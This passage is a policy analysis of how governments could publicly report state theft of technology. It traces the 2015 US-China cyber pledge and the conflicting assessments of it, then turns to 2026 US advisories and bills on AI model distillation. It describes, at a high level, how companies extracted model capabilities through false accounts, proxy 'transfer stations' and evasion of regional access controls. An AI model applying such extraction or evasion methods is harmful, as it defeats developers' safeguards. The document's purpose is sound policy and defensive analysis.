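The people responsible for theft may also care less about a bad grade. An interior minister can take credit for getting the country off a watch list, but an intelligence service that steals a valuable model has probably pleased its own government. Outside pressure might work better on companies than on the state, because a Chinese developer that wants foreign customers or investors has something to lose if a credible report names it. Kelley and Simmons studied governments, so their results do not test this.

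Carnegie and Carson's warnings also need adjusting. They note that publicity makes little difference when states already assume violations are common, as most governments do about spying. But they also think rules are most fragile when new, as a no-theft commitment would be. If the first few reports all found violations and no consequences followed, other governments might decide the promise was worthless.

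The threat mechanism looks weaker for AI theft than for nuclear weapons. In the nuclear model, a frightened state can match its rival only by breaking the rule, but a developer that learns of a theft can improve its security without breaking any promise, making the next theft harder. Governments might still retaliate by stealing. Even so, publicity has a defensive use that the nuclear model leaves out, which is a reason to warn potential victims even when the thief will not back down. Publicity cannot undo a theft of model weights, because the thief can keep a copy.

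Carnegie and Carson studied officials' decisions, and Kelley and Simmons studied laws, so neither pair measured whether people believed the accusations. A government can pass a trafficking law to please the United States while rejecting all of the report's claims about it. Belief would matter more for AI theft, because allies and customers would have no reason to respond to an accusation they did not accept. Testing what makes people believe an accusation would require experiments that show some people a bare accusation, others the evidence behind it, and others a second government's endorsement. The success of the trafficking reports is a poor substitute for such a test, because local journalists and charities can check much of what those reports describe.

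## What have public reports on state theft of technology achieved so far?

Security companies, think tanks and US agencies have published reports on state theft of technology since the 1990s. Some helped bring about the closest precedent for a no-theft commitment, the promise on cyber theft that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on September 25, 2015. Over the next three years, several organizations publicly assessed whether China was keeping that promise and reached different conclusions. US law also requires regular reports on technology theft, but none of the four main reporting requirements calls for an assessment of whether China has kept its promise.

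### What Obama and Xi promised

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's visit states that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The promise covers trade secrets and other confidential business information. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same sentence. The two governments therefore agreed at least on the text, unlike in their 2026 statements on AI in military decisions.

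The promise followed more than two years of public accusations. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people who profit from such theft, and that summer newspapers reported that his administration was ready to use it. According to *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official to negotiate. The reports and indictments made the charge hard to ignore, but China answered them with denials and made the promise only when sanctions looked close.

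The promise binds governments, so a freelance hacker's theft breaks it only if a government knowingly supports the theft. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, suggested that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to make its hacking easier to deny.

The promise also covers only theft by computer. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, issued the same day, has a broader line covering misappropriation by any method, which China also published. But in that line the two governments only affirmed what states "should not" do, whereas they pledged not to commit cyber theft themselves.

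Intent is the hardest condition to judge. The United States maintained that governments may hack for national security but not to help their companies. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues wrote in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (2015) that China appeared to accept this distinction for the first time. But Segal and Laskai point out that a thief might want a defence contractor's designs, or a technology with civilian and military uses, for either reason. AI models would raise the same problem, since an army and a company can use the same model.

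The two governments defined none of these terms and set no penalties. They agreed to set up a hotline and hold a high-level dialogue twice a year, but the dialogue was meant to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Nobody had the job of reporting whether either government was keeping the promise, so outsiders with data or an interest in the answer began doing it.

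### Was China keeping its promise?

The security company CrowdStrike published the first assessment of compliance on October 19, 2015, less than four weeks after the announcement. Menn (2015), in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*, reported that hackers CrowdStrike associated with the Chinese government had tried to get into seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals, and that CrowdStrike's software had blocked the attempts. The first attempt came the day after the promise. Addady (2015) counted 11 attempts on the company's timeline.

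Because CrowdStrike stopped the hackers before they took anything, it had to infer what they wanted. According to *Chinese Cyberattacks on U.S. Companies Continue, Report Says* (2015), the company judged that the intrusions mainly served "to facilitate theft of intellectual property and trade secrets" rather than traditional intelligence collection. emptywheel (2015), a national security blog, replied that this was not proof of economic spying. Carr (2015), in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, disputed the attribution and thought Beijing might well be keeping its word.

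The critics were right that a victim's industry is weak evidence of a hacker's purpose, since hackers can target a technology company because of its government customers. Three weeks was also a short time for an order from Xi to reach every hacking unit. CrowdStrike had good evidence that attempted intrusions were continuing, but not that China had decided to break the promise.

FireEye, another security company, published much fuller data in June 2016. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for its interests. It counted 262 network intrusions by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. The number of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage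 Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported, citing security executives and government advisers, that China "appears to be abiding" by its promise.

However, FireEye did not think the promise had caused the decline, which had begun more than a year earlier. Its analysts noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid bad publicity. They attributed the longer decline to Xi's reorganization of the army and campaign against corruption, to public exposure of Chinese hacking, and to pressure from the US government. FireEye had a commercial interest in showing that public exposure works, since it had bought Mandiant. Still, the decline began soon after the indictments of May 2014, which fits its explanation.

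Some hacking continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups got into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, hackers collected data on navigation software and packed it into compressed files, probably to take it away. Navigation software has military uses, such as in missiles, and commercial ones, such as in delivery services. FireEye wrote that such cases were difficult to classify without seeing how the thief used the data.

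Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that the change was part of Xi's effort to bring the military further under his control. Two years later, the U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) described continuing Chinese activity "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. Most operations that investigators had detected against private industry targeted defence contractors or suppliers of IT and communications. Commercial motives are hardest to separate from military ones in attacks on such companies, and the center did not say whether China had broken its promise.

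The US Trade Representative was much blunter in a 215-page report published in March 2018, which Asia Times quotes as finding that the Chinese government had "conducted and supported cyber intrusions into US commercial networks" for over a decade. Its November *Update Concerning China’s Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) added that the theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March.

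The evidence for an increase over those eight months was weak. Some of it came from security companies' observations between mid-2017 and mid-2018, a period mostly before March. In a survey by the company Carbon Black, 68 percent of professionals who respond to cyberattacks named China as the source of attacks they saw, but USTR gave no earlier figure for comparison. USTR also cited new indictments, but the most detailed one, about the theft of jet engine technology, concerned hacking that prosecutors dated to between 2010 and 2015, before the promise.

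Two officials with access to secret evidence agreed with the trade office. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said in November 2018 that China had "obviously" not kept its commitment. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, as Segal and Laskai report. Neither published the evidence.

Outside specialists were less sure. In 2018 James Lewis of CSIS told the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity that "most people think" the deal was holding. An industry source told the publication that observable theft had decreased but not disappeared. CNAS likewise found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms.

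China had made similar promises to Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the G20 group of large economies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) examined three of these promises with partners in the United States and Germany. ASPI's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) reports that China was "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of all three.

This comparison was useful because a government that breaks its word to three countries is harder to excuse than one in a dispute only with Washington. But the published evidence was uneven. For the United States, ASPI cited the trade office's March report, so the two verdicts were not independent. For Germany, it cited an industry association's estimate that cyber espionage affected 53 percent of companies, which did not separate China from other culprits. For Australia, it cited an attack on a university and the theft of secrets from a company,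 reportedly Rio Tinto, years before Australia's agreement with China. *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* (Segal 2018) says the researchers also interviewed officials and security companies, so they may have heard stronger evidence than they could print.

Later reports reached similar conclusions. CrowdStrike saw a "significant increase" in attacks on Australian targets in the first half of 2018, mainly from China, according to Inquirer's *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets*. ASPI's follow-up study, *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, found that such theft was growing among states more generally.

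### Why the verdicts differed

| Assessment | Evidence | Point of comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, October 2015 | Blocked attempts against seven customers | None | Hackers linked to China were still seeking trade secrets |
| FireEye, June 2016 | 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups | Early 2013 onwards | Steep fall that began before the promise |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center, July 2018 | Intelligence and security companies' research | Before September 2015 | Lower volume, but continuing |
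| ASPI, September 2018 | Public reports and interviews | The wording of three promises | Clearly or probably in breach |
| USTR, November 2018 | Public material and consultation with other agencies | March 2018 | Theft continuing and increasing |

Most of these verdicts can be true together. Chinese intrusions could have fallen by 90 percent between 2014 and 2016, doubled by 2018 and still been far below their 2014 level. An official could then report either progress or a relapse in 2018, depending on whether the comparison was with 2014 or 2017.

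The security companies also counted different things. FireEye counted only successful entries, so it would have left out the blocked attempts that CrowdStrike reported. Both relied mainly on what they saw while protecting their own customers or investigating breaches for them. FireEye acknowledged that it saw more in some regions than in others, depending on where its customers were, but considered the overall picture reasonable. If hackers had moved on to start-ups that could not afford such protection, FireEye's count would have fallen even if theft had not.

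Hackers had also become harder to detect. ASPI found that China had shifted commercial spying from the army to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, which were reportedly much more skilled. Security experts cited by USTR said Chinese hackers were using generic tools that left few distinctive traces. Some targeted companies that manage other firms' computer systems, so a single intrusion could expose many clients. Segal therefore argued that the right measure was the effect on American economic interests, not the number of attacks. That measure is better in principle but much harder to calculate, because a victim may not learn for years what the thief did with its secrets.

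Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed hacking. Beijing may never have intended to stop, and may have sought diplomatic credit for a reorganization it already wanted. Or it may have reduced its hacking for a time, then decided it had little to gain from restraint once Donald Trump imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Under the first explanation, public pressure led China to hide its hacking better, while under the second it produced some real restraint for as long as relations allowed. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

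Finally, there was no agreed test of what counted as "commercial". CrowdStrike judged by the victim's industry, while FireEye often declined to judge. In his March 2018 memorandum (Federal Register, 2018), Trump stated that the thefts supported China's "military modernization" as well as its economic development. That is a reasonable complaint, but the promise did not forbid theft for military purposes. An assessor who counts every stolen business secret will find many more breaches than one who requires evidence that a company received the secret.

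The trade office also had a practical reason to reach a firm conclusion. It was working under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against unreasonable foreign trade practices. The administration imposed tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese imports in July and August 2018, and on another $200 billion in September. Cyber theft was one of four complaints behind the tariffs, along with forced technology transfer, unfair licensing rules and state-directed investment. But according to Asia Times, Trump's adviser Peter Navarro told reporters that the estimate of harm did not include cyber theft.

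China replied with its own tariffs and a 71-page paper accusing Washington of "trade bullyism". The administration had mixed the theft finding with a general trade dispute, which gave the finding serious consequences but made it hard to say what China would have to do about hacking to end them. New (2018) noted in *US Section 301 Update On China* that the November report ended with only a vague intention to keep monitoring.

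### Four standing duties to report

In 1994 Congress told the President to report every year on foreign industrial espionage against American companies, and counterintelligence officials produced the first report in 1995. Congress later allowed a report every two years. The public editions mostly described methods and targeted technologies, and usually avoided blaming particular governments. The 2011 edition, *Foreign Spies Stealing US Economic Secrets in Cyberspace*, was unusual in naming China and Russia as the main culprits. It added to the public pressure that led to the 2015 promise, but it came out four years earlier and no one can isolate its effect.

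In December 2014 Congress added a requirement for a yearly report on economic espionage in cyberspace through 2020. The only public edition appears to be the one the National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued in 2018. World IP Review's *Report highlights links between cyber espionage and IP theft* (2018) dates its release to late July, more than three years after the first report was due. The center presented this edition as an addition to the 2011 report and cited none from the years between. Earlier reports may have gone to Congress in secret, but the public had no yearly reports in which to see the decline that FireEye had measured.

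The 2018 edition named China, Russia and Iran, several hacking groups and a number of people under indictment. It did not name the American allies that had also stolen technology, calling them only "countries with closer ties to the United States", and it identified no Chinese company that had received stolen secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center listed general options for the government's response, such as sanctions and diplomatic protests, but wrote that many details of the response were too sensitive to publish, so the public could not tell what action had followed the findings.

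The 2014 law's definition of espionage is also much broader than the 2015 promise. It covers obtaining proprietary information by "fraud, artifice, or deception" and requires no proof that the thief wanted to help a company. If officials considered an AI model's answers proprietary, a report under this law could have described the use of false accounts to distil the model, but being included in the report would not have made this a breach of the promise.

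The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 targets offenders more than countries. It requires the President to send Congress a yearly list of foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The President must then sanction them or waive the sanctions. The first list was due in mid-2023.

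No list under the act appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any administration has met the deadline. The first sanctions under the act seem to date from February 2026, when the United States targeted a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor. The link to sanctions gives a listing force, but it may also give officials a reason to leave a name off, just as trade policy gave the State Department a reason to raise Malaysia's trafficking grade.

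The act might apply to AI theft. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from an AI policy think tank, recommends considering the act for use against companies that distil American models without permission. But the act covers only trade secrets, and lawyers disagree about whether distillation takes any. The memo therefore recommends that Congress add a provision to a pending AI bill treating these companies as having engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. The act's existing text would apply much more clearly to a company that stole model weights.

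The most dependable of the four is the Special 301 report, which the US Trade Representative has published every spring since 1989. (It is separate from the 2018 Section 301 investigation.) The report places countries with poor protection of intellectual property on a Watch List, a Priority Watch List or, in the worst cases, a list of Priority Foreign Countries. Being named a Priority Foreign Country can lead to an investigation and tariffs. The United States gave China this label three times in the 1990s and obtained agreements in 1992, 1995 and 1996 on stronger laws and action against piracy.

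China has been on the Priority Watch List since 2005. It has strengthened some of its intellectual property laws in that time, but its continued listing shows that regular reports and bad grades are not enough to end a dispute. The report measures how well a government's laws, courts and police protect foreign companies' rights, rather than state theft itself. A government could improve all three while its intelligence service kept stealing.

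### What a recurring report would need

None of these reports both appeared regularly in public and judged whether a specific promise had been kept. Special 301 appeared regularly, and ASPI compared China's conduct with its promises, but only in a single study. The Compliance Report does both for arms control. Officials would need a few things that the earlier writers lacked to do the same for technology theft.

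They would need a written test of commercial purpose, preferably one that both governments had accepted. The criteria might include whether a company received the stolen data, whether the victim did any military work, and whether the theft matched a company's known needs. Some cases, like the navigation software, would still be hard to judge. For those, it would be more honest to report a "concern", as the Compliance Report does, than to either accuse China or say nothing.

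Officials would also have to count the same things against the same baseline each year. A change in the number of blocked attempts, successful intrusions or confirmed losses does not establish a change in the other two. Officials would need data from beyond one company's customers, and would have to say when a new source of data, such as a new group of victims, had changed the totals. Thefts by insiders would need separate treatment, because a count of network intrusions would miss them. UTS (2026) reviewed an Australian study of the cost of espionage and found its estimate for insiders poorly grounded.

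A recurring report should also record improvement. When intrusions fell in 2015 and 2016, the fullest public account came from a company that sold protection against them. If the US government had published its own figures each year, China would have received some official credit for the decline, and perhaps would have had a reason to keep intrusions low. When American officials announced in 2018 that China had broken its promise, other governments could have compared that claim with what the same officials had written in 2016 and 2017.

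## Could a government publish recurring findings on AI theft?

A government could publish findings on AI theft every year without a new treaty. The United States published some in 2026, though on no fixed schedule, and two bills in Congress would require regular reports and a public list of offenders. But the bills deal mainly with distillation, and officials would apply a definition from American law rather than judge whether China had kept a promise.

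### What Washington has done so far

On April 23, 2026, the White House released NSTM-4, a memo in which Michael Kratsios accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share information with AI companies, work with them on defences and "explore a range of measures" against the culprits. The promises the article describes do not include regular public reporting.

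The accusations then became more specific. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in July a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory alleges that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. It also describes their methods, such as buying access through a grey market of proxy services called "transfer stations".

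This advisory is the closest thing yet to a public finding on AI theft. But agencies issue advisories to help companies defend themselves, and they don't have to publish another one next year.

The two bills would create that duty, but neither appears to be law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July (Office of Speaker Johnson, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's text. In early October the House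 and Senate were still reconciling their versions (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). On November 15 Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the act (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

On August 5, four senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act (U.S. Senate, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, 2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a newer bipartisan bill would have a federal standards agency write guidance on resisting distillation.

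### The bills beside the arms control statute

Both bills would require officials to determine which foreign companies and people had carried out "model extraction attacks" on American models. The bills define an attack as extracting a model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve false credentials, evasion of access controls, or a breach of terms that forbid this use. Officials would also have to identify those who sell accounts to people a developer has barred because of their location.

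The table compares the statute that requires the Compliance Report with the House bill as Huizenga introduced it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026) and the U.S. Senate bill.

| Question | Arms control statute | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do officials judge? | Whether countries keep their agreements and commitments | Whether foreign companies and people carried out extraction attacks | Same as the House bill |
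| Who judges? | The State Department | The State Department assesses; the Commerce Department reports to Congress | The Commerce Department does both |
| Must the intelligence chief concur? | Yes | No | No |
| When is it due? | April 15 every year | Assessment 180 days after the bill becomes law; report after 210 days | Same as the House bill |
| What if it is late? | The Director of National Intelligence sends a substitute by June 15 | No fallback | No fallback |
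| How often does it recur? | Yearly, with no end date | Yearly updates for three years | Yearly updates for three years |
| What does the public get? | An unclassified report, without the classified annexes | A list of attackers, online for up to five years, and a guide to defences | A list with no time limit, and a guide to defences |
| How does a case end? | Officials report on it until they resolve it and explain the resolution to Congress | No removal procedure; the list covers attacks "in the past year" | Same as the House bill |
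| What penalties follow? | None automatically; some repeated breaches require an assessment of compensating steps | A committee votes on export restrictions; the President may block property | Export restrictions and blocked property, unless the President grants a waiver |
| Do officials assess American conduct? | Yes | No | No |

The public might learn much less from the attackers list than from the Compliance Report. The public list must display "information" about each attacker, which could be a full account of the evidence or just a name. Both bills also require an unclassified report to Congress, with an optional classified annex, but it would go only to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, and neither bill requires publishing it.

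The yearly updates are also weak, because officials would only have to report "additional" offenders, not whether the companies in the first report had stopped. A company that gave up distilling would presumably drop off the list after a year without an attack. But nobody would have to check that it had stopped, explain the removal, or hear an appeal from a company that believed it was wrongly listed. The arms control statute handles this better, because it requires officials to follow an issue until it is resolved.

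The House and Senate bills differ most in their penalties. Under the House bill, a committee of agencies would vote on adding attackers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. The committee would consider only attackers that officials identified after the first assessment. This could give companies that stop a second chance. The President could still block the American property of any company that officials had identified. Under the Senate bill, both penalties would be compulsory from the first assessment, unless the President certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

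Huizenga's June version moves the assessment and the list to the Commerce Department. This is practical because the department already runs the Entity List and deals with the companies concerned. But its staff probably have less experience than the State Department's in judging whether another government has kept its commitments.

In either form, the bills would require officials to identify any government agencies that gave "material assistance" to the attackers, which is one useful starting point for judging a government's compliance. If China ever committed not to steal AI technology, Congress could have officials compare those facts with the commitment. Congress could also borrow the intelligence chief's concurrence, the fallback for late reports and the duty to follow up old cases.

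### Would the bills cover stolen weights?

Both bills were evidently written with stolen weights in mind, since their opening statements of purpose list "model weights" among the capabilities that foreign companies acquire through extraction attacks. But a statement of purpose doesn't forbid anything, so whether the bills cover stolen weights depends on their definitions.

The House bill counts extraction as an attack only where "such querying" meets one of the conditions about fraud, access or terms. Querying means sending prompts to a model. A hacker who copies a model's weights from a developer's server sends no prompts, so the bill probably does not cover the clearest kind of AI theft.

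The senators wrote "such extraction" instead. Breaking into a server circumvents technical access controls, so the Senate bill could plausibly cover a hacker who takes the weights, but only if the hacker's purpose is to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. Making a working copy is arguably replication, but a defence lawyer could reply that someone who only runs the stolen model has not built another one.

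Insider theft is a bigger gap. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Neither definition clearly fits an employee who takes knowledge of how to design or train a model, since both concern extracting capabilities from a finished one. A report on AI theft in general would need separate categories for weights, insiders and distillation. Otherwise readers might take an empty list to mean that no weights had been stolen.

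### Proving that a theft happened

Officials investigating distillation have to prove separately that a company sent the prompts and that it trained a model on the answers. A developer's account records can help show who sent the prompts, but the accused company holds most of the evidence about training.

The bills would let officials infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries, coordination between accounts, a focus on particular capabilities, and a match with another model's development schedule. These clues are sensible but not conclusive, because a company testing a rival's model before launching its own might also send many queries about coding at that time. Officials would have a stronger case if they also had a witness, an internal document or the training data.

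Parts of the September advisory show why drafts need careful checking. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models they said DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those models until August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating its own models during that year, so the agencies may have given the wrong end date. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it because OpenAI gives away its weights under a permissive licence.

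Neither problem refutes the main accusation. But an accused government can use a small error to cast doubt on everything else. In the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies did not explain how they knew which models the companies had used. A yearly report with a formal concurrence would give officials more time and more reason to catch such mistakes.

When weights are stolen, the developer's records may show a large transfer of files to an outside machine. Investigators may then be able to prove the theft without knowing who received the files. If the thief deleted the records, the developer may never notice the theft. The thief can also run the stolen model privately, where no outsider can examine it.

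### From a company to its government

Even a proven theft by a Chinese company would not show that China had broken a promise. Officials would have to establish how the government was involved, if at all. It might have known nothing, known and done nothing, supported the company in general, supported the theft, or ordered it.

Under the usual rule in international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state would break a promise not to "knowingly support" theft, the wording from 2015, if it knew about the theft and helped, even if it did not control the thief.

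Plenty of evidence shows that the Chinese state helps AI companies. According to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China, leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. This support would count under the bills, which cover material assistance to the attackers for any purpose. An official could therefore correctly report that a Chinese agency had helped an attacker even if the agency had only bought shares in it years earlier.

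Evidence that a government both knew about theft and helped with it makes a better case than evidence of either alone. If a ministry learned that a company was using thousands of false accounts to collect answers from an AI model, then gave the company computing power to train on those answers, that would be a good example of knowing support. The evidence would be much weaker if the ministry had funded the company before learning about the accounts, or had paid for an unrelated project.

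Diplomatic warnings matter here because they establish when a government was told about alleged theft. Just Security cites reports that on April 24 the State Department told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. If such a message named a company and included evidence, the Chinese government would struggle to claim ignorance of the alleged theft if it supported that company afterwards. An accusation without evidence would be weaker proof of knowledge, because a government can know about an accusation and honestly disbelieve it.

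### Illustration: an entry on an imagined pledge

The illustrative entry below follows the form of the Compliance Report. It is written as if the United States and China had promised, from January 1, 2026, not to "conduct or knowingly support" AI theft, and had defined theft to include extracting a model's capabilities through false accounts or evasion of access restrictions. No such pledge exists, but the facts about the companies come from the September advisory.

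| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Finding | The United States has concerns about China's adherence to its commitment in 2026. |
| Conduct | Moonshot AI extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By mid-2026 Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Chinese companies used proxy services to get round American developers' regional restrictions. |
| Analysis | The Chinese government was likely aware of the companies' distillation. The United States does not have enough information to determine whether a state body carried out, ordered or supported it. |
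| Efforts to resolve the matter | The United States sent Beijing a formal message in April. It will ask China what it knew, and ask it to act against the proxy services. |

Most of the advisory's details would not count because a promise does not cover earlier conduct. According to the agencies' dates, the DeepSeek campaign named in the advisory ended in mid-2025, and Alibaba's and MiniMax's took place late that year. StepFun's continued into early 2026, so officials would have to separate what it did before and after January 1.

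The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" supports a concern but not a finding of non-adherence. The agencies did not claim that a state body did the distilling, so "conduct" does not apply. Awareness would satisfy "knowingly" but not "support", and the agencies called it only likely. When American intelligence analysts follow their standard scale, "likely" means a chance of about 55 to 80 percent.

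On the public facts, the best argument for a tougher finding of non-adherence is that China knew about the distillation and kept supporting the distillers with state funds and subsidized computing. But the agencies did not say when the government learned of the distillation or which campaigns it knew about, and the House committees' foreword describes support for the industry in general. If this evidence were enough, a government would break the pledge whenever it failed to cut off a subsidized company that misbehaved. Two governments could agree to such a strict rule, but "knowingly support" does not state it clearly.

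Officials could move to a finding of non-adherence if they learned, for example, that a state laboratory had commissioned the extracted data or that a ministry had paid for the proxy accounts. The classified evidence may already include something like this. Officials could drop the concern if China investigated the companies and closed the proxy services.

A pledge could also make the judgment easier by requiring each government to act against companies on its territory once it receives good evidence of theft. Officials would then only have to show that China had received the evidence and done nothing. The United States would have to accept the same duty towards American companies.

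### Publishing without helping the thief

Officials would face the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, because the evidence that makes a finding believable can also show the thief how to avoid detection. The developer may also worry that customers will leave if they learn how intruders got in.

One of the September recommendations depends entirely on secrecy. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers so the answers would be less useful for training. A distiller who knew which accounts a developer suspected could throw away the answers those accounts received and open new accounts.

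Under both bills, sharing information with the government would be voluntary, and officials would need a developer's express permission to publish its confidential information in the list. Developers would probably share little without that protection. But the protection also gives the victim control over some of the evidence, including any that weakens the case against the accused.

Officials could reduce the problem by describing the kinds of evidence they had without publishing the evidence itself. In an entry, they might disclose that two developers' records and an independent intelligence source pointed to the same company, and how confident the agencies were. They could also separate what they had confirmed from what they had only heard from the victim. Readers still couldn't check the finding, but they could distinguish a well-supported accusation from a company's complaint that the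 government had only repeated.

A yearly report would often come too late to warn an AI developer about a current attack, so the government could send urgent warnings in private or through advisories. It could save the fuller account for the yearly report, because after several months the developer may have fixed the weakness that the thief used.

### Illustration: how little a clean year proves

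A yearly report with no finding against a country could be only weak evidence that the country had kept its promise. A simple calculation illustrates this. The numbers are invented and are not estimates about China or any other state.

Suppose that before the report comes out there is a 30 percent chance that the country stole AI technology that year. If it did, officials have a 40 percent chance of detecting and reporting the theft, and they never report one that did not happen. Over 100 such years, the country would steal in 30, and officials would catch it in 12 of those, leaving 18 undetected. Adding the 70 years without theft gives 88 years without a finding, and the country stole in 18 of them, or about 20 percent.

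A clean report would therefore lower the chance of theft only from 30 percent to about 20 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance of theft before the report and *d* is the chance of detecting a theft, the chance after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

A report of no thefts is more informative when detection is better. With a 90 percent chance of detection, such a report would lower the probability of theft to about 4 percent. Secrecy has the opposite effect. If officials detected 40 percent of thefts but moved half of those findings to a classified annex, the public would see only 20 percent of thefts, and a public report listing none would lower the probability only to about 26 percent.

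Several clean years in a row are stronger evidence than one if each year gives officials a separate chance to detect theft. If the country either stole every year or never did, and officials had an independent 40 percent chance of catching it each time, three clean years would reduce the probability of theft to about 8 percent. But a country that relied on a well-placed insider might escape detection every year for the same reason, in which case the second and third clean reports would add very little.

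For this reason, officials should not call a country compliant just because they found nothing. They could write that they had no evidence of theft, then describe what they would have been able to detect. Account records from five developers might provide good evidence about large distillation campaigns against those five, but would provide almost none about stolen weights.

### Objections to a public list

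The strongest objection is that legitimate research could count as an attack. Under both bills, training a model on another model's answers in breach of the developer's terms can be an attack even without fraud, large scale or commercial purpose. The bills also cover any foreign attacker, not just those from China or Russia. A British university group that trained a small model on Claude's answers for a safety study could technically count as an attacker if Anthropic's terms forbade it.

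Both bills exempt training that the developer permits and describe authorized training as a legitimate research method, but the exemption lets private companies decide who counts as an attacker, through terms they can rewrite. Officials would probably ignore a small academic project, but if they identified the group as an attacker under the Senate bill, sanctions would follow unless the President waived them. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on criticism of the House bill, describes a better test that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That test would protect most researchers and still cover the campaigns that the agencies described. It would not protect a researcher who used false accounts to study a model's flaws on a large scale, so a specific exemption for safety research would also help.

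The same report describes a worry that officials would rely on accusations from AI companies, which compete with the accused. Much of the early evidence came from these companies. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House's China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Anthropic and Google also made disclosures, as Just Security recounts. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* responds that a government assessment would add evidence to a debate that has so far depended on the companies' disclosures. It would do so only if officials checked the claims themselves and published some of the results. A simple way to require this would be the critics' proposal to publish a summary of the evidence for every listed company.

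People also disagree about how closely to tie the list to penalties. Just Security defends the House bill's optional sanctions because the President can delay them, or offer to hold them back if a company stops. Compulsory sanctions would remove this bargaining power. They would also give diplomats a reason to keep a company off the list, as Malaysia's trafficking grade showed. The Senate bill's waiver partly answers both points, because a president who wanted a deal could leave the company on the list and openly waive the sanctions. Officials should bargain over the sanctions and not over the facts, but neither bill protects the people writing the assessment from pressure to change its findings.

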